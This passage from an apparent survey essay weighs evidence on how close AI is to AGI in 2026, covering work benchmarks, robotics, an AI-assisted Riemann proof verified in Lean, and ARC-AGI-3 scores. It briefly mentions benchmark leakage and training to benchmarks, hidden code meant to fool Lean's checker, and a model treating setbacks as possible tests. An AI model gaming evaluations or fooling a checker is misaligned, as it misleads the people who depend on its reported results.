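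Hong and colleagues give other reasons. Developers often design benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people. They choose tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of what a job requires. Companies also sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. In Epoch's October test, the models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included too much information to communicate anything clearly.

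A single average score can't show which model is better at work, either. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments that gives partial credit. Fable 5.2 was ahead on Epoch's tasks.

### Physical work

All of these jobs are done on a computer, whereas nurses, plumbers and cooks also need manual skill. Robots already do some physical jobs reliably, but usually each robot does one job in a setting that engineers have prepared. Factory arms weld car bodies on lines built around them, and driverless taxis carry passengers within set areas of several cities. A general-purpose robot would have to do different jobs in unfamiliar places, such as clearing the table and mending the tap in a kitchen it had never seen.

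The 2026 evidence for that kind of generality comes mainly from simulation and demonstrations. RoboDojo tests how well an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. In Anthropic's own runs, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 39.4% for Opus 5.5 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the model also outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. A company video shows Fable 5.2 using physical robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. Anthropic also says the model's control of robots improved even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do.

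This is fast progress for a model not specialized for robotics. But a simulated robot cannot break a glass or injure anyone, and a video of successes does not show how many attempts failed. Neither shows how often the robot completes a day's work in an unfamiliar building without help, which an employer would want to know.

Whether this delays AGI depends on the definition. Definitions based on cognitive tasks, such as those of Genewein and colleagues and of Burnell and colleagues, do not require a body. High-level machine intelligence plausibly requires one, because it must do most human professions and many of them involve physical work. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but says it still falls well behind people in important parts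 of many tasks. He acknowledges that his definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument that AI capability will change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" in their sense even though both transformed society. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future, and advise how to treat it, in contrast to the picture of AI as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity.

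The prediction depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People and organisations adopt the products, and finally they change how they work to take advantage of them. With electric motors, the last stage took decades, and many factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators limit how fast such fields can change.

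Reliability is a large part of the gap between a method and a product, because a model that can do a task may still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan stresses that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Fable 5.2, for example, met 82% of the requirements in Epoch's tasks but completed none of the tasks to standard.

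One of Mollick's experiments illustrates the difference between making a product and getting people to buy it. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. From that one instruction, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects for equipment sales representatives, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and produced the first issues and a marketing plan. The business will reach $20,000 a year only if enough sales representatives pay for the newsletter.

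The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores is a much stronger reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than the explanations of its popularity that critics have sometimes offered. The best score went from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, and general-purpose models achieved this across very different trades, without a company first building a product for each one. Narayanan and Kapoor object that benchmarks and exams are poor predictors of economic impact, but the index consists of complete jobs, and people judge the results against work that clients had mostly paid for. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that people like the essay mainly because they would like it to be true, but even if they do, that is no reason to think the essay wrong.

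Mazeika and colleagues add that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they took next. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new kinds of work as they appeared, so the comparison with earlier machines might not hold for the workers it displaced.

Adoption can also be quick once the work is good enough, as with Epoch's charts. But Epoch is a small group of AI specialists, and anyone there can check a chart at a glance. A hospital that wants to automate diagnosis has to satisfy regulators, insurers and doctors, and mistakes in diagnosis are harder to spot. The essay's prediction is compatible with both quick and slow adoption, so it is hard to test in the short run.

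In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people, but they find it strange that a single release should change anyone's view of where AI is going. The same caution applies to Fable 5.2's jump on the Remote Labor Index, although scores had already risen from 2.5% to about 21% before that model appeared.

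Slow adoption matters less for judging whether AGI is near than for predicting effects on jobs and economic growth, because an AI is no less capable if a hospital waits ten years to use it. Poor reliability is a more direct objection to the claim that AGI is near, because a system that fails more than half of its projects does not yet match the professionals who completed them.

Hong and colleagues recall that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to hand his own job to AI. It failed every task, but Ho predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. If models score close to 100% on the Remote Labor Index by then but still cannot do Ho's work, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right to distrust benchmarks, even one built from paid jobs.

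## The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, the same month that Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on all of Epoch AI's office tasks, an internal version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof on 20 November, and the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean confirmed it the next day. No earlier result is better evidence that AI can go beyond leading human experts at hard intellectual work. But it comes from a field where a computer can check whether an answer is right, and people disagree about how much it implies for other fields.

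### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about one in 13 of those up to a million. A smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes below any given number. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498.

The hypothesis concerns how large this error can get. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected it to the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

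ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

The same function equals a product with one factor for each prime, so it carries information about all of them. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and found an exact formula for the number of primes up to x. In that formula, each point where the function equals zero adds a wave to the smooth estimate. The wave's height grows roughly as x<sup>β</sup>, where β is the real part of that point.

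Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and hardly affect the count. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If this is true, the error in the smooth estimate never grows much faster than √x. When x is a trillion, √x is a million, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. A zero with a real part of 0.8 would allow errors of the order of x<sup>0.8</sup>, which is about 4 billion for the same x.

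Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, and few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. Many had published theorems that assumed it or a broader version of it. Alpöge's proof also covers one broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for functions that describe primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 7. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that this broader result is "vastly more important" than the original.

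### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, a user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, names m + n as half of the total, and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a few basic axioms (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Hindustan Times). This check requires no understanding of why the argument works, so the kernel can check a proof of 17 million lines in the same way as one of three lines.

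Until recently, writing an advanced proof in Lean took people years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 with a multi-year grant. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the whole project in eleven days, with about 14 million lines of code.

Lean can accept a file that does not prove the Riemann hypothesis. The file might prove a different statement or rely on something unproved, such as a step marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel could also have a bug, or the file could contain code designed to make the kernel accept an invalid proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describe how mathematicians ruled out each possibility.

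| Possible fault | How the checks excluded it |
|---|---|
| The theorem is not the real hypothesis | Comparison tools matched it to the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
| The proof assumes something unproved | It uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The kernel has a bug | Several checkers, written separately in different languages, accepted the proof |
| Hidden code fools the checker | The checkers ran on an exported copy that contains no working code |

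The first check was easier because number theorists had already stated the hypothesis in Lean, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so Alpöge could not choose a more convenient version. Anyone who wants to be sure needs to understand only that short statement and the definitions behind it, not the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files, which contain 17,374,215 lines. One independent checker accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes. Con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026).

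Buzzard, who helped with the verification, said that "we know the proof is correct" but not what the proof is. Until now, checking a proof has meant following its reasoning, so whoever checked it also learned from it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that the author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

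Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage", and within days researchers at Anthropic had cut it to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 working years to read, and the shortened version about five weeks.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The main evidence on this is Alpöge's own four-page note. He dates the start of the work to 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker result keeps the real part of every zero below some fixed number less than 1 but does not lower that bound to 1/2. He reached the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

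Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the mathematician's approach to a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a related statement with polynomials in place of whole numbers. His method limits the number of solutions, N, that an equation can have. It uses an auxiliary polynomial of degree D that has a zero repeated m times at each solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N × m is at most D, which limits N to D/m.

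Mathematicians show that a polynomial's zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude first found new ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem. These led to a substitute for the repeated zeros, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each standing in for one repeat. Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed √X lifts, or a million for primes up to a trillion. A longer chain gains more but also adds more error, and this length balances the two.

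Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces long passages of the note, in which Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He says there were tens of contributions as striking as the length of the chain. In a footnote, he says he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and his summary of them might make no sense.

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he published the day after its shares began trading, so he had a reason to praise the model. But he also had a strong reason to claim the hard parts of the proof for himself, and he credited them to Claude instead. His account is probably fair in outline, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the Lean code which ideas came from Claude.

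On this account, AI did not do the research alone. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new partial result about the zeros. By November, Claude had a mathematician choosing the direction and OpenAI's weaker result as a guide, and Anthropic may also have been using a better model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

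### Mathematics in 2026

*The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that as recently as January, the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at "about the level of a contest problem". In May, an OpenAI model working without human help disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points.

In September OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. This version allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result without the force. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of them.

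On 6 October OpenAI released 721 manuscripts at once, all written by an unreleased model. Lean had checked about 42% of the main results. News.at's *Mathematik und KI* reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest, and that it withdrew three papers the next day. Other major results followed:

- In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).
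- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.
- On 24 November OpenAI released a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

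Benchmark scores rose just as steeply. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level problems with definite answers. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Few subjects have a clearer answer than mathematics to the second of the five questions, whether there is a measured quantity with a trend, although this tier can no longer track further progress.

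### How far off the forecasts were

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians and a frequent user of AI, guessed in October that a proof might come in 2050. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* says he expected a proof to need a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. Alpöge published 35 days after Tao's guess.

Other forecasters did a little better. The forecast on the site Metaculus was for the 2040s in July and for 2035 a week before the proof. Mowshowitz notes that many users of the site rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of the year. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a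 Riemann proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and said anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

A few people did expect it. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds, with Litt on the other side, that there would be a proof by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200.

Tao's reasons are more informative than his date. Either the proof uses mostly known mathematics, and he was wrong that it needed a new kind, or it contains a new kind, and he was wrong that present AI could not help to create one. In both cases, an expert's sense that a problem needs new ideas is weak evidence that AI will take decades to solve it.

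The proof does not mean that every forecast about AI is too slow, because people remember the predictions that a famous event overturned, and this event was in the subject where AI was improving fastest. Within a week of the proof, traders raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

### Whether the ability extends beyond mathematics

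Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so within number theory Alpöge and Claude may have come close to Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which is to outperform a whole research field. Their lead over other mathematicians is somewhat less clear because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already written a 940-page attempt without AI, though it still has gaps. More importantly, superintelligence has to cover nearly all cognitive fields.

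Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks the proof has implications beyond mathematics. He argues that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, but the same process might be able to enrich it further. Omni's *AI-chefen* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, also takes the proof as a sign that superintelligence is near.

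Yudkowsky adds that sceptics could dismiss earlier successes by saying that those famous problems happened to be easy for AI. They cannot easily dismiss this proof that way, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This is a good argument about mathematics but a much weaker one about other fields, because nobody chose the hypothesis as a sample of intellectual work in general.

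Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A plausible reason is that mathematics and coding have reliable checkers, which can mark any number of attempts during training, so the model always learns from correct feedback. A reliable checker also makes it worthwhile to keep guessing. If each attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, 5,000 independent attempts will produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time, and Lean will identify it.

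Most other work lacks such a checker. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. If a fraction p of the attempts are correct, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

When p is 0.1% and f is 1%, this share is only 9%. A reviewer who accepts just one in a hundred bad answers would be excellent in most professions, yet ten out of eleven answers they accept here would be false. With Lean, f is practically zero.

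Yudkowsky's claim and the newsletter's suggestion could both be true. AI might become superhuman at everything testable and remain mediocre at everything else. Much then depends on how much of AI research is testable. Researchers can measure whether a change to a training method improves a model, but each test can take days and cost a lot of money. They must also decide which measurements matter, and no program can check that decision.

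The ability may not be confined to checkable work, since Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the previous best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. But Anthropic may have trained the model separately for this kind of work, in which case the gain did not come from mathematics.

The best evidence that AI's strength is confined to work a program can check comes from mathematics itself. AI has been extraordinary at proofs, which Lean can check, but poor at explaining them clearly, which only a reader can judge. Calegari found OpenAI's October papers badly written despite some outstanding ideas, and Alpöge decided not to publish Claude's written account of the Riemann proof because he considered it unreadable "slop". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions a failure in physics, where an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, or fragments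 of text, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak evidence, since no human has produced one either.

An AI company could test the question directly by training a copy of a model further on only mathematics and code, then comparing it with the original on work that people judge, such as Epoch's office tasks. A large improvement would favour Yudkowsky, and little or no change would favour confinement. AI companies already have the models and computing power to do this.

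Fields with definite but slow tests would provide a second kind of evidence. A clinical trial shows fairly clearly whether a drug works, but it takes years, and nobody can run 5,000 of them to see which succeeds. If AI advances in drug design or materials science as it has in mathematics, Yudkowsky is right that a definite test is enough. If it advances only where tests are quick and easy to run, the ease of testing was the important factor, and his argument applies to a much smaller part of science.

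Mathematicians are also looking for new concepts in the proofs. Subtracting three from two made no sense until someone invented negative numbers, and Lean could not have shown that they were worth inventing. An AI that regularly produced such ideas would be doing valuable work that no program can grade. Keating found that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University has since condensed its argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Keating's first impression is that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients". Tao says mathematicians have so far learned almost nothing from it.

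## Learning unfamiliar tasks, and the claim that present methods cannot reach human level

When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, it could draw on more than a century and a half of published mathematics. People can also learn with very little prior information, such as when they work out how to play a game whose rules nobody has explained. François Chollet, an AI researcher, treats this ability as the core of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Several researchers argue that the present kind of AI will never meet this standard.

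### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the goal.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version of one game, ls20. The player moves around a map using four controls. On level 1, the player has to discover that the exit door opens only with a key of the right shape, and that a certain object changes the key's shape. Level 2 adds refills for the limited supply of moves, and level 3 gives the key a colour. On level 8, the player can see only part of the map.

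Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by at least two people, not that a typical person would solve them all. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on the number of moves. If h is the number a typical successful person needed for a level and a is the number the AI needed, the AI's score for that level is

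(h / a)<sup>2</sup>

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%, at which point the foundation stops the run. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game, which is more than the 25% it would get for finishing all five levels with twice as many moves.

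When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games from that spring to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, the 1970s arcade game, and scored zero. In a game called ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, and it never recovered from the mistake.

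Scores then rose very quickly. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and noted that the benchmark would be out of use by the end of the year if the trend continued. That happened in about two months. The table combines ARC Prize's results with the November scores from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

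| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scoring formula exaggerates the jump somewhat, because an AI that goes from using five times as many moves as a human to using the same number raises its score 25-fold. But most of the early failures were failures to understand the games. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it learned to win. But in the adapted setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many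 on average.

### Why the setup matters

OpenAI announced an "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the same model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it has and what it remembers between requests.

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The adapted harness preserves that reasoning and condenses the record of the game when it grows too long. The choice of harness matters more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapted harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

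The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier argument over which harness, the technical setup around a model, is fair. ARC Prize wanted identical conditions for every model, while OpenAI objected that no benchmark tests a model without a harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it still thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness.

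Identical conditions make sense for comparing models, but the adapted score seems more informative for judging whether a machine can do what people do, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapted harness also contains no advice about the games. A harness built at Duke University does contain such advice, so much of the intelligence behind its results came from the people who wrote it. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

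Part of the original difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes five text games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games, and people did not use fewer moves than models on them, as they had on the originals. But the imitations were only approximate, and Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% shows that a model could read the original grids well enough to win once it had a good strategy.

It is harder to tell how far the skill extends. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that AI companies, deliberately or not, trained their models on large numbers of puzzles resembling its two previous benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's number code for colours without being given it. A developer could similarly train a model on invented grid games, because a program can detect a win. The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones, which should prevent models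 from relying on memorisation, but general practice at working out small games might still help.

ARC Prize does not describe Astra as AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A new job has few of these properties and lasts much longer than a game.

### Long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* finds the largest gap in long-term memory. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors based their definition on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. The definition gives equal weight, 10% of the total score, to each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A score of 100% would be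 AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the ability to store long-term memories into learning associations, remembering the meaning of something, and remembering its exact wording. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three.

A system could therefore score 90% without being able to remember anything new from one day to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system would count as generally intelligent, and objects to giving memory the same weight as speed. One alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that a very low score in one area sharply lowers the overall score. For example, GPT-5's working memory score is 43.8% as an ordinary average of four parts but 1.9% as a geometric mean, because it scored zero on the part that involves sound. This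 method fits the intuition that a person with no memory could not hold most jobs, however good their other abilities.

The zero arises because the numbers in a model's neural network normally stay fixed once training ends. Updating them after every conversation is possible but tends to cause catastrophic forgetting. The same numbers store many skills at once, so an adjustment that records a new fact can damage something the network had already learned. Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without this damage, has been a research problem since the 1980s.

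Developers usually work around it by giving the model a written record, such as the conversation so far, a file of notes, or a database the model can search. Reynolds regards this as a way to fake persistence. If a test covers the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, a model that uses its notes well deserves some credit, much as an employee who relies on a diary does.

The 2026 results suggest that notes work well for hours but less well for longer projects. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from harnesses that differ mainly in what the model retains, so comparing them almost directly measures the value of memory. With enough memory, the model learned each game faster than people did. But Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 struggled with memory on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It also did badly for other reasons, such as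 treating every setback as a possible test.

METR's experiment with outside contractors showed that familiarity with a job helps a great deal. An AI that cannot turn months of experience into skill remains like a contractor new to the job, even if it can read the notes very quickly. Learning from long experience is one of the steps still missing on the way to AGI. Several partial methods exist, but nobody has shown that any of them works over a whole career.

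### How much data a model needs

People also learn language from far fewer words than AI models do. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, so Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times as many.

The ratio compares a model that starts from random numbers with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. After training, the comparison can look very different. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game, so the need for enormous amounts of data applies more to a model's initial training than to what it learns later. This matters for how soon AGI could arrive, because a company pays for the initial training once and can then copy the result. It matters more in fields with little data, such as a particular firm's internal customs or the treatment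 of a rare disease.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Some critics argue that no amount of data would be enough to reach human level. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present what they consider a formal proof that learning from data cannot produce human-like or human-level cognition in any practical amount of time.

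They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions, including perfect data and any learning method she likes. The data consists of pairs, each with a situation and something a person might do in it. She needs a method that finds a computer program, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour in new situations is human-like more often than chance. In symbols, the program has to satisfy

P(human-like response) ≥ P(human-like response by chance) + ε

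where ε can be small but must not shrink away to practically nothing as the situations become more complex. This is a very low standard, which makes the result sound stronger. If it is infeasible to find a program that barely beats chance, it is surely infeasible to find one that behaves like a person.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method exists, and that it finds such a program whenever there is one.
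2. Take a puzzle in which somebody supplies a source of examples and a guarantee. Either some short program gets every example right, or no short program does better than chance. The task is to say which. Earlier work in complexity theory showed that this puzzle is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
3. Run the learning method on the examples and test the program it produces on fresh ones. If the program beats chance, the first case holds. If not, the second does.
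4. The method has now solved an NP-hard puzzle quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that this is impossible, so the method cannot exist.

The logic is sound, but in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out a mismatch in the paper he criticizes. Its introduction is about data on human behaviour, while its proof allows the data to follow any pattern from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, including artificial patterns that encode extremely hard puzzles. He argues that the theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern the proof allows, but not that human behaviour is among the hard ones.

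For example, Sudoku with grids of any size is as hard as the puzzle in the proof, yet a phone instantly solves the one in the newspaper. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language research, reported a talk by van Rooij with a similar restriction: the learning problem is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to show that learning it is hard, and nobody has one. The repaired proof would also have to account for how real learning systems favour some patterns over others, and those preferences may suit human behaviour well. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning can produce AGI.

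The theorem's low standard creates another difficulty for its defenders, because language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Writing is human behaviour, so at least that part of human behaviour must be easier to learn than the worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI systems built in the near future "at best decoys", imitations that mislead scientists about how the mind works. That may be a good warning for cognitive science, but it has little bearing on what machines can do. A machine could be excellent at proving theorems even if its methods were too inhuman to be a good model of how a mathematician thinks.

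### The argument from complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible for a different reason. They hold that no model people can make, with or without computers, captures how complex systems such as human beings and their surroundings behave. An important premise is that these systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, such as repeated rolls of a die, a long enough record shows how often each outcome will occur in future. Wars, markets and conversations keep producing new conditions, so past data is a less reliable guide to how they will develop.

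This is a real problem for any system that learns from records, and it may explain some of the failures on open-ended office work. But it doesn't prove that machines can't reach human level, because people have no exact model of the unpredictable world they live in either. They rely on rough expectations and revise their plans when something surprises them. To match them, a machine would need to cope about as well, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting a complex system accurately.

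Landgrebe and Smith also reject benchmark evidence, arguing that test questions leak into training data, many tests are badly made, and companies optimise for them. The Gemini 3 episode shows that such leaks can happen. But this explanation can't cover the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no proof to leak, and it fits the Remote Labor Index poorly because people judge each piece of finished work.

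### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts that machines will surpass people one day. But for years, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued that large language models would not reach human-level intelligence. At the end of 2025 he left to set up Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that takes a different approach.

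One of his arguments concerns errors. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

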